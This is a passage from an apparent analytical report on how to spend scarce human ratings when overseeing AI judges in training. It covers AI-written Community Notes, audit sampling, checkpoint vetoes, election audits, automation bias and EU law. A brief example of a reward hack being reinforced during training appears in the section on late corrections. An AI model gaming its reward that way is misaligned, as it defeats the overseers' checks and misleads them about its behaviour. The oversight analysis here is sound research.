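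AI accounts' output grew from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026, by R Street Institute's count. The Community Writer wrote several times as many in June, but X showed only about 9% of them. The share may have fallen from 18% because raters were busier or the posts were less promising, and the two counts may also treat withdrawn notes differently.

The outlet Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes X showed in the first three weeks of May 2026, and attributed the accounts to hobbyists and researchers. According to Miller and colleagues, however, X's own writer, which uses several accounts, produced 52% of the notes shown in June, though volunteers still decide which notes appear.

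#### Have human writers lost ground?

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. In June, 42% of posts with a shown note had notes only from AI, and 30% had notes only from people. People submitted a fairly stable 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until March, according to R Street Institute's data.

X's figures give a reason to doubt that AI notes have been added without reducing the number of human-written notes shown to readers. The daily number of shown notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and 20 September 2026. The Community Writer produced 52% of shown notes in June. If its share was the same in September, all other writers together produced 0.48 × 186, or about 89 notes for every 100 shown a year earlier. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so shown notes by people would have fallen by more than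 a tenth. A change in the news could also explain such a fall.

### Raters and delay

A note can't appear if too few people rate it, however good it is. In June, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. R Street Institute estimates that X would have shown another 6,193 AI notes during its study period if enough people had rated the 7,040 that were waiting. This assumes that the waiting notes are as good as those that reached a verdict. The true number is probably lower, because people may skip notes they don't find helpful.

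Raters also neglect claims that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd (2026)* reports that writers propose as many notes on these claims as on easy ones, but that the notes get fewer ratings and are less likely to appear. AI can help write more of these notes, but that doesn't fix the shortage of ratings.

AI notes use fewer ratings per shown note than human notes do. R Street Institute counted 304 ratings per shown AI note and 908 per shown human note. X's figures for June imply a similar gap. The Community Writer received 22% of all ratings and produced 52% of the shown notes, so other writers used almost four times as many ratings per shown note. These totals overstate how many ratings it takes to decide whether to show a note, because they include ratings of notes that failed and people can keep rating a note after it appears.

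These studies don't track the number of raters over time, so it isn't clear whether AI writers have attracted raters or driven them away. Another format shows how easily raters' attention runs out. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which AI drafts and then revises in response to people's suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes, but X treats each version as a new note that needs new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes.

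Faster writing has done little to shorten the wait for a verdict. Among notes that reached a verdict in R Street Institute's data, the median time from submission was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. The monthly median fell from about 7.5 hours to around five by early 2026. AI can still save time before submission. When the Community Writer and another writer both submitted notes on a post in June, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later withdrew. But Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, which found that notes often appear after a post's most viral stage.

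The ratings may also be less independent than they seem. Raters gain standing when their ratings match a note's final verdict and lose it when they don't, and new contributors need enough standing to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors (2026)* warns that this could encourage raters to rate as they expect others to. Ten such ratings would carry less information than ten independent ones, as was true of the panels of AI judges with correlated errors.

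### Why this is not an audit

A developer who only audits can process millions of outputs with few human ratings. Community Notes requires a human decision on every note it publishes, which ties its output to the raters' capacity:

notes shown = total ratings / ratings used per shown note

In the seven months R Street Institute studied, volunteers gave about 33.6 million ratings and X showed about 40,800 notes, or roughly 820 ratings per shown note. If every shown note had taken as few ratings as the AI-written ones did, the same number of ratings would have covered about 2.7 times as many shown notes. X uses quotas, filters and withdrawals to save ratings in this way. Beyond those savings, more drafts only lengthen the queue unless more people rate notes.

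Using human ratings as a training reward would quickly exhaust this capacity. At ten ratings each, the 9.8 million gradings in the Gemma run would take 98 million ratings, nearly three times what X's volunteers supplied in seven months.

The errors differ too. Community Notes keeps out notes that people reject, but it leaves good notes unpublished when nobody rates them, and it has no routine check for notes that convince raters but are wrong. Independent experts could check for these by auditing a random sample of the notes X has shown. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a set of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that study came out before AI models began writing notes.

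## Dividing a fixed number of human ratings among the three uses

X uses its volunteers' ratings for one decision, whether a note appears. A developer who trains a model with AI judges can divide human ratings among three uses. Adjudicating disagreements between the judges corrects individual rewards, a random audit estimates how often the judges are wrong, and a veto stops unacceptable outputs or checkpoints. Audits aimed at groups with few passes, as in the LeetCode experiment, count as corrections here because they don't sample at random.

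The benefits of audits, vetoes and resolving disagreements have no common unit. For example, the developer's plans for an error estimate determine how many corrected rewards it is worth giving up to make the estimate more precise. The developer can still calculate what each way of dividing the ratings gives up.

### A worked budget

Suppose a panel of AI judges has passed or failed 100,000 outputs and the developer can afford 2,000 human ratings. The judges are unanimous on 80,000 outputs and wrong on 5% of them. They split on the other 20,000, where the majority is wrong 40% of the time. That makes 4,000 shared errors and 8,000 errors among the splits, so 12% of all verdicts are wrong. Suppose also, for now, that the human raters never make mistakes.

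If the only aim is to correct rewards, all 2,000 ratings should go to splits, where they correct about 800 errors. But then nobody checks the unanimous verdicts. The developer would know that splits add about 8 percentage points to the total error rate, but unanimous verdicts could add anything from 0 to 80.

To estimate the total, the developer rates a random sample from each group and weights each group's error rate by its share of the outputs, 0.8 and 0.2. With n_u ratings of unanimous cases and n_s ratings of splits, the variance of the estimate is:

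variance = (0.8² × 0.05 × 0.95) / n_u + (0.2² × 0.40 × 0.60) / n_s = 0.0304 / n_u + 0.0096 / n_s

One more unanimous rating lowers the first term by about 0.0304 / n_u², and one more split rating lowers the second by about 0.0096 / n_s². At the best division these two reductions are equal, since otherwise moving a rating from one group to the other would help. This gives:

n_u / n_s = √(0.0304 / 0.0096) = 1.78

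Under Neyman allocation, each group's share of the ratings is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. With 2,000 ratings, about 1,280 go to unanimous cases and 720 to splits. Outcomes vary more among the splits (a standard deviation of 0.49, against 0.22), but unanimous cases get more ratings because there are four times as many of them.

| Unanimous cases rated | Splits rated | Errors corrected | Standard error of the total error rate |
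|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 800 | no estimate possible |
| 500 | 1,500 | 625 | 0.82 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 0.63 points |
| 1,280 | 720 | 352 | 0.61 points |
| 1,600 | 400 | 240 | 0.66 points |

Each rating moved from the split cases to the unanimous ones means 0.35 fewer corrections on average. The first 500 moved are the most useful, because they make it possible to estimate the total error rate, placing it between roughly 10.4% and 13.6%. The next 500 lower the standard error by 0.19 percentage points, and the 280 after that by only 0.02. A developer who wants both to correct errors and to estimate their rate could reasonably stop at 500.

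Even 800 corrections would remove only one error in 15. Direct correction with so few ratings can't improve the overall reward much, which is a reason to use some of the ratings instead for an estimate that covers all 100,000 outputs.

### When nobody knows the error rates

The developer has to guess the 5% and 40% figures before paying for ratings. A bad guess does little harm when both groups are large. A developer who expected 10% of the unanimous verdicts to be wrong would rate about 1,420 of them and 580 splits, and the standard error would still be 0.62 points.

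Small trial samples are riskier. If the developer first rates 20 unanimous cases, there is a 36% chance that the judges were right on all of them. The observed variance would then be zero, and the formula would allocate no more ratings to that group. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a small trial can make Neyman allocation less efficient than dividing the ratings equally.

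Two papers that first appeared in April 2026 tackle this problem. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, learn the variances while the ratings come in. Their target for each task q, which could be a survey question or a group of outputs, is:

n_q ∝ √(w_q A_q / c_q)

Here w_q is the task's importance, c_q is the cost of a rating, and A_q is the variance left after making the best use of the AI predictions. If split cases took four times as long to rate as unanimous ones, for example, the ratio of split to unanimous ratings would halve.

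The method starts with three ratings per task and estimates A_q from them. It adds a bonus to each estimate, which is larger when the estimate rests on few ratings. It then gives the next rating to the task where, according to these adjusted estimates, a rating would reduce variance the most for its price. The bonus brings the method back to tasks whose first few ratings happened to agree. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gets a similar effect by randomly drawing a plausible variance for each group before each choice.

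In simulations with 100 tasks, Ye and colleagues' method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an equal division with the same AI correction. On a real survey of 68 questions, the reduction was at most 4.5%, and the equal division did better below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. Most of the shortfall came from yes-or-no questions. When the early answers leaned one way, the estimated variance fell and the method moved on to other questions while its estimate was still inaccurate. Unanimous verdicts from AI judges carry the same risk, because a rater will usually confirm them.

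Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, instead predict each question's A_q from earlier surveys, before anyone has answered it. Their method reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% in one survey and 10.5% in another, compared with dividing respondents equally and ignoring the AI predictions. Knowing the variances exactly would have reduced it by 14.5% and 17.1%. A bad prediction of A_q makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, because the prediction only decides how many people answer each question.

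A developer could similarly begin with the error rates from the last training run. But both papers tested fixed sets of questions and fixed AI predictions, whereas outputs change during training even if the judge doesn't. Ye and colleagues leave predictions that change during labelling to future work.

Sampling each group in proportion to its size needs no variance estimates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with proportional sampling and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true variances. Equal numbers gave the largest error because some groups were tiny.

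Adaptive methods also make uncertainty harder to state accurately. When Liu and colleagues used trial ratings to set the allocation and then pooled all the ratings, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88–94% of the time.

### When the raters make mistakes

The table shows how many of 1,000 verdicts would be wrong if each human rating had a 25% chance of being wrong, raters erred independently, and the human verdict replaced the judges' verdict.

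| | Judges alone | One rater | Majority of three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | 400 | 250 | 156 |
| Unanimous cases | 50 | 250 | 156 |

Overwriting with a single rating removes errors from the splits but adds many to the unanimous cases. If the developer spends all 2,000 ratings on splits, errors fall by 300 instead of 800. With the 1,280–720 division, overwriting removes 108 errors from the splits but adds 256 to the unanimous cases, so the rewards would have 148 more errors than if nobody had rated anything.

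Overwriting a reward with the human verdict helps only where people are wrong less often than the judges. In this example, the developer should use ratings of unanimous cases to measure errors, not to change rewards. When one rater contradicts a unanimous panel, the panel is still right 86% of the time. That falls to 68% after two contradictions and 41% after three, so the human verdict is more likely to be right only after the third.

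Using three raters per item makes each label more reliable but covers only a third as many items. When the judges disagree, 2,000 ratings would settle 667 cases and remove about 163 errors, compared with 300 if each case got one rating. The extra raters make sense when a single label has a large effect, for instance when it is used as an example in the judge's instructions. When the judges are unanimous, the majority of three raters is wrong more often than the judges are. It takes nine raters to bring the majority's error rate slightly below the judges', at 4.9%.

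Noise also distorts the measurement. Raters would contradict 27.5% of the unanimous verdicts, although only 5% are wrong. A developer who knows the raters' error rate can correct for it:

(0.275 − 0.25) / (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.05

With 1,280 ratings, the standard error of this figure is 2.5 points, four times what it would be with perfect raters. The figure is also very sensitive to the assumed rater error rate. If the developer assumed 24%, the estimate from the same ratings would be that 6.7% of the verdicts were wrong. Having two people rate some of the same items helps to estimate the error rate, since raters who err independently 25% of the time disagree on 37.5% of items. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often and look more accurate than they are.

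#### How consistent real raters are

Recent studies suggest that this much noise is plausible for subjective judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts. The typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in PluriHarms. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because similar prompts can deserve different scores.

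In the survey that Ye and colleagues used, people answered the same questions twice. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the agreement between their first and second answers averaged 0.82. The AI's predictions of their answers scored 0.76, so a large part of the AI's apparent error may have come from people answering inconsistently.

Comparisons seem steadier than scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people judged the aesthetic quality of the same items both ways. Individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when people compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. Some raters gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time, and others did so 81% of the time.

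Adding raters can't settle every disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed about AI safety because they held different clinical philosophies. An average of their ratings may match none of those views. In such cases the 25% is no longer an error rate, and the developer has to choose a standard before counting mistakes.

### What a rating costs

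The price of a human rating varies greatly with the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid 8.3 cents for each human label on whether a TikTok comment was hateful, compared with a tenth of a cent for each GPT-5.2 label. At 8.3 cents each, 2,000 human ratings cost $166.

Unreliable workers raise the price of usable ratings. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, for about 41 cents an example. The researchers discarded unreliable workers' answers but still had to pay for them, which raised the cost to 93 cents per usable example. Local students cost 69 cents an example.

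Experts cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that price, and assuming ten minutes per rating, 2,000 ratings would cost about $167,000, a thousand times as much as the hate-speech labels. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) paid 38 experts $48,700 to annotate and clean data, or about $1,280 each.

The strongest AI judges aren't always cheap either. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that having three crowdworkers label an example cost £0.41, and estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36. A smaller model on the researchers' own machines would cost at most a quarter of a cent.

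Whether an expert is worth the price depends on how the rating is used. Suppose experts are wrong 5% of the time and crowdworkers 25%. When the AI judges disagree, an expert rating removes 0.35 errors on average and a crowd rating 0.15, so one expert rating is worth 2.3 crowd ratings. For measuring the error rate when the judges agree, one expert rating gives as much precision as 7.5 crowd ratings, because raters' own mistakes easily obscure rare errors. A developer with a few expert ratings and many crowd ratings should therefore use the experts to audit agreements and the crowd to settle disagreements.

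### When the answers come late

The pronoun task took people one to two hours per 100 examples, so 2,000 ratings would take 20 to 40 hours of work. In the sentiment study, crowdworkers finished within two days and students took several weeks. The Gemma run described earlier completed its 300 updates in about 12 hours, so a correction that took two days would have arrived after training ended.

In a longer run, a late correction applies to an output from an older policy. Suppose a hack made up 10% of outputs when people rated them, but training had reinforced it to 40% by the time the ratings arrived. The old sample would contain only a quarter as many examples of the hack as a new sample of the same size. Reweighting the old examples, as DIPO does, makes up for only part of this.

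Sending the correction to the judge avoids much of this problem. In the worked budget, 1,280 ratings of unanimous cases find about 64 errors. Suppose half of them have the same cause, such as a preference for confident-sounding answers. Changing the rewards directly would correct only those 32 cases. But they represent about 2,000 similar errors among the 80,000 unanimous cases, so new instructions to the judge that fixed three-quarters of these errors would correct 1,500. The judge would also score later outputs better, even if the ratings took two days.

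The new instructions may also cause mistakes. If they reversed 1% of the 76,000 correct unanimous verdicts, they would add 760 errors and cancel half the gain. The developer needs fresh random ratings after each change, because the old error rates were measured on a judge that is no longer in use.

### Ratings for a checkpoint veto

Delay matters less for a veto over a checkpoint, since the developer can wait for the answers before continuing or releasing the model.

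Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen outputs from a checkpoint and find nothing unacceptable. If 1% of its outputs were unacceptable, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

This is just under 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n clean ratings give a limit of roughly 3/n. Using all 2,000 ratings this way would lower the limit to 0.15%, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. A test that allows one violation needs 473 ratings to show that the rate is below 1%.

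The limit applies only to the kinds of prompts in the sample, not to prompts from people trying to provoke bad outputs. For a model that answers a million prompts a day, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 unacceptable answers a day.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests ten checkpoints that each have a violation rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one produces a sample with no violations. A developer who releases the first checkpoint that passes therefore needs a stricter test.

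If raters miss a quarter of the violations, 300 clean ratings can only support an upper limit of about 1.3% on the violation rate. If they also object to a quarter of the acceptable outputs, they will raise about 75 false alarms in 300 ratings of a flawless checkpoint. Vetoes work best with a rule that people can apply reliably, like the one about the bottom of the screen in Pong.

#### Has the update made the model worse?

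A developer may also want to veto an update that lowers the model's accuracy. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use human labels and an AI judge to decide whether an update improved accuracy, reduced it or barely changed it. They collect one label at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary significance test after every label and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false decisions.

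The method works like a series of bets against a hypothesis, such as "this update is not an improvement". The test starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the labels contradict the hypothesis. The test rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches 40, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision at or below 5% whenever the developer stops.

Neyman allocation performs badly here. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a prompt correctly, the expected variance is small and the prompt is rarely labeled. Each label then carries a large weight, so a single one that contradicts the judge could wipe out the stake. To prevent this, all bets must stay small, and evidence builds up slowly even if no label ever contradicts the judge. Zhou and colleagues therefore give each prompt a minimum chance of being labeled, proportional to how far the true result could fall below the judge's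 prediction.

Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels as the new method in simulations and 9.5 times as many on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions whose answer keys replaced human raters. It did worse with a better judge. In the hardest simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels when the judge was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when the judge was 99.9% accurate. Choosing prompts at random, with the same correction for the judge's errors, needed only 1.16 times as many labels as the new method in simulations and 1.36 times as many on MMLU-Pro, so it is a safe fallback for a developer who wants a simple method.

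#### One rating, two answers

A rater who audits a verdict can also say whether the output is unacceptable, which takes little extra time. If 500 randomly chosen unanimous cases from one checkpoint contain no violation, the violation rate among that checkpoint's unanimous cases is below about 0.6%. Ratings from earlier in training can't support this claim because they cover outputs from older versions of the model.

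In the worked budget, the developer could therefore keep 300 ratings for the final checkpoint and use 500 on unanimous cases and 1,200 on cases where the judges split during the run. With accurate raters, this would correct about 505 errors and estimate the judges' error rate with a standard error of 0.83 points. With raters who are wrong a quarter of the time, the developer would overwrite the judges' verdicts only on splits, which would remove about 180 errors. The developer would then have to use more of the ratings to measure how reliable the raters are.

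## Whether sparse human involvement keeps a reward legitimate

In the worked budget, people rate 2,000 of 100,000 outputs, and AI judges alone decide the reward for the other 98%. Those 2,000 ratings may be enough to measure the judges' error rate, but they don't show whether the people affected by the finished model have reason to accept the standards it was trained on. Most research on that question concerns elections, public offices and workplaces, so its findings need some adapting before they apply to a training run.

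### Acceptance, authority and accuracy

A referee's wrong call stands because both teams agreed to play under that referee. A spectator who saw the play correctly has no authority over the game. A decision can therefore have either legitimacy or accuracy without the other.

Many social scientists treat legitimacy as a matter of public opinion. Christina Pan and colleagues, who study content moderation on social media, define perceived legitimacy as "the acceptance of authority by those subject to it", which a survey can measure. Philosophers more often ask whether an authority is justified, whatever people think of it. People may accept a bad arrangement because nobody told them how it works, or reject a fair one because it decided against them.

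*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, a philosophical article in Political Studies, concludes that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI would damage political legitimacy. It also distinguishes governance by AI from governance of AI. A training run involves a little governance by AI when AI judges score outputs, and some governance of AI when people write the judges' principles.

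Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts, and *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) uses this division in its experiment. Input legitimacy depends on whether those affected had a say, throughput legitimacy on whether the procedure was fair and transparent, and output legitimacy on whether the results are good. For a reward, these correspond roughly to who chose the principles, how people check the judges, and how the model behaves. Accuracy mainly affects output legitimacy.

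### How election audits work

Elections provide the strongest example of a small human check supporting a very large machine count. In a risk-limiting audit, machines count the paper ballots, then people read a random sample by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes this as a recount that stops once there is strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the outcome.

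The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. *Auditing Elections* explains that with a limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which then replaces the machines' result.

Suppose the machines report that one candidate beat another by 55% to 45%. One standard method keeps a running score, T:

1. Start with T = 1.
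2. Draw a ballot at random. Multiply T by 1.1 (0.55 / 0.50) if it is for the reported winner, and by 0.9 (0.45 / 0.50) if it is for the reported loser.
3. Stop and confirm the result if T reaches 20.
4. Otherwise keep drawing, or count every ballot by hand.

If the race was really a tie, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1, so T does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, or 5%. Zhou and colleagues use the same betting logic to test model updates.

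When the reported result is right, the average number of ballots needed at a 5% risk limit is roughly:

ballots ≈ 2 × ln(20) / margin² ≈ 6 / margin²

Auditors need to check far fewer ballots if the machines recorded how they read each one, because people can then compare each paper ballot with its record. A misread ballot can change the gap between the candidates by two votes, so a ten-point win can be wrong only if the machines misread at least 5% of ballots. If 59 random ballots all match their records, an error rate that high is unlikely, because the chance of 59 matches would be less than 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

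| Reported result | Ballots to read, on average | Ballots to compare with the record, if all match |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | about 150 | 29 |
| 55–45 | about 600 | 59 |
| 51–49 | about 15,000 | 299 |
| 50.5–49.5 | about 60,000 | 598 |

These numbers depend on the margin and hardly at all on how many people voted, so 600 ballots can be enough for a city or a country. Verified Voting's *What is a risk-limiting audit?* also explains that close contests need more ballots and clear wins need fewer. If a sample is inconclusive, auditors draw another and may continue to a full recount, according to the Carter Center, which observes elections.

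### What carries over to a training run

A developer could use this method to check a claim that people prefer a new checkpoint to the old one. If people prefer it by 55% to 45%, about 600 comparisons would usually confirm the claim. If raters make mistakes a quarter of the time, the same preference would appear as 52.5% to 47.5%. The margin is half as large, so the number of comparisons needed rises to about 2,400.

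The small sample is only part of why people can accept an audited election. Voters mark the ballots, so the public sets the standard that the audit protects. Officials draw the sample at random after the machines report their totals, so nobody can prepare those ballots in advance. A rule set beforehand determines what happens if the evidence is weak, and a losing candidate can go to court. The case for sparse human involvement depends on all four conditions: people set the standard, the sample is random, the findings are binding, and those affected can contest the result.

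Random sampling is the easiest condition for a developer to meet. Making audit findings binding is harder, because people can't regrade a whole training run the way they can recount an election. The developer would need another consequence for a failed audit, such as a written commitment to return to the last checkpoint that passed.

Contesting a reward is harder still. A Texas school district can ask for a second reading of a pupil's essay, but people who use a chatbot never see the scores that shaped it. They could report bad answers, and the developer could send a random sample of these reports to raters. The raters would then at least see cases that matter to users.

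An election audit checks whether the right candidate won, which can be true even if the machines misread thousands of votes. Similarly, an audit of a reward could confirm that the AI judges are right on average but miss that they consistently mark down answers in one dialect. To find this bias, the developer would have to sample answers in that dialect separately.

### When reviewers defer to the machine

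A human check adds little if the person goes along with whatever the machine decided, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. To study it, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has people classify an aircraft, shows them a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and then lets them reconsider. Some recommendations are wrong, so researchers can count how often people abandon a correct answer.

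Automation bias can be large even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

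Deference like this would make an audit underestimate how often AI judges are wrong. If the judges are wrong on 5% of their verdicts and reviewers who can see those verdicts catch only a fifth of the mistakes, the audit would measure an error rate of 1%, and every correction based on it would be too small.

The best answer to the worry that human raters will defer to AI judges is that people can't defer to a verdict they haven't seen. Human scorers in Texas don't see the automated engine's score, and a developer can hide the AI judges' verdicts from auditors just as easily. In adjudication, a rater may know that the judges disagreed without knowing which judge chose which response. The developer can also include outputs with known faults and measure how many the raters catch.

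This reply works less well for a release veto, because the person deciding has to rely on test results and summaries, many of which AI models may have produced.

### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that another danger is that the human nearest an automated system may take the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a situation that automation had given them little chance to practice.

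A person who approves checkpoints could end up in the same position. Suppose 0.5% of a checkpoint's outputs are unacceptable and the reviewer judges a random sample of 300 outputs without error. The chance of seeing no bad output is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. If the model later causes harm, the reviewer's signature will be on the approval, although they did nothing wrong.

A developer can reduce this risk by holding people responsible for the decisions they control. Whoever chose a sample of 300 should answer for the faults a sample that size is likely to miss. The reviewer should be able to demand more ratings or stop the release, and the developer should publish the sample size along with the approval. These steps stop the developer from using one employee's approval to avoid blame, though they don't make the check more accurate.

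Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight they require. He also argued that the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. On this view, a few human ratings might do more harm than none, because they would reassure the public without fixing anything.

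Green would still allow human oversight, but he proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. A random audit can supply some of that evidence, but Green's objection still applies if the developer is free to ignore the result. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the company both set the standard and decided whether the model met it.

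### Whose judgement the raters supply

Raters are usually neither elected nor drawn at random from the people a model will affect. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired about 40 contractors to supply human feedback. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that this group did not represent everyone who would use the models. Collecting fewer ratings can make raters even less representative, since 2,000 ratings may come from only a handful of people.

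One answer is that raters don't always need to be representative. Election workers who read ballots by hand don't need to represent the voters, because the voters' marks leave them little to decide. A rater who checks whether an answer lists exactly five museum artefacts also has little to decide. A rater who decides whether an answer is respectful has much more influence over the standard, so it matters more who that person is.

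For such questions, a developer can select raters at random from the public or require agreement between groups, as Community Notes does across political viewpoints. Neither method guarantees that people will accept the result. In an experiment with American Facebook users, Christina Pan and colleagues found that people considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of ordinary users, but that legitimacy depended more on whether participants agreed with a decision than on who made it.

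### What people accept in experiments

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked 294 people to rate decisions by a computer program and 305 others to rate decisions by humans. Each person read 30 scenarios about repairing potholes, funding schools, assigning police patrols, providing health services or granting parole. The scenarios also varied in their mistake rate, from 10% to 50%, and in who, if anyone, supervised the program. Participants rated their agreement that the decision was legitimate from −100 (strongly disagree) to +100 (strongly agree).

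| Who decided | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program with a human overseer | +8.94 |
| Program, with citizens told about it | −3.86 |
| Humans | −8.72 |
| Program, with neither | −26.39 |

Human oversight raised the program's rating by about 35 points compared with no oversight and no notice. Each increase of ten percentage points in the error rate lowered the rating by about 11 points, so adding an overseer had about as much effect as cutting the error rate by more than 30 percentage points.

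Yet the scenario described only an organisation hiring a professional to oversee the decision, not the overseer correcting anything, and the error rate stayed the same. The result is good evidence that people want a human involved, but it supports Green's worry that a token overseer can win acceptance. Compared with merely notifying citizens, oversight made the biggest difference for parole, where it added 19 points. For potholes it added about two points, which was not statistically significant.

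Lünich and colleagues compared two ways of choosing sites for wind turbines in an experiment with 1,205 people in Germany. Either an AI system or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and human officials approved the proposals in both cases. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, on a five-point scale, and the researchers found no difference in throughput or output legitimacy. Ordinary planning rarely includes a citizens' council, so the AI version might have compared better with normal practice.

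That experiment didn't test AI deciding alone, but two of the researchers had done so in an earlier experiment on the EU budget, with 572 participants. People rated AI alone below human politicians on all three kinds of legitimacy. When politicians chose among AI proposals, people rated the process about a quarter of a point lower than politicians alone on input legitimacy and no worse on the other two kinds.

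Acceptance also depends on the task and changes over time. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, reports that 56% of people found automated risk scores for parole unacceptable and 57% said the same of automated screening of job applications. It also describes a 2018 experiment in which people thought algorithms were about as fair as humans for scheduling work but less fair for hiring. People might likewise be more willing to accept an AI judge that counts items in a list than one that decides what is kind.

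*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of about 1,500 people each in Switzerland, one in early 2022 and one in mid-2023. The share who wanted humans alone to make decisions rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, but the researchers couldn't isolate its effect. Attitudes may well have shifted again since.

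More recently, Fulay (2026) tested in *AI and Collective Decisions* whether people accept decisions they dislike. The experiment used an AI interviewer to collect personal experiences related to policy questions and displayed them next to predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the display considered the process more legitimate. A developer could similarly publish people's reasons for a principle alongside it. But the display didn't change any decision, so the higher legitimacy ratings don't show that the decisions were better justified.

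None of these experiments varied how many decisions a human reviewed. In the hybrid versions, officials approved the final decision, and Waldman and Martin's overseer had no stated workload. The results suggest that people care about human involvement, but they don't show whether reviewing 2% of verdicts would satisfy them.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, routinely approving the machine's decisions doesn't count as human involvement, which must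 be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's highest court applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A person's final approval therefore doesn't make a decision human if an automated score has in effect already determined the outcome.

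Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and grading pupils. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

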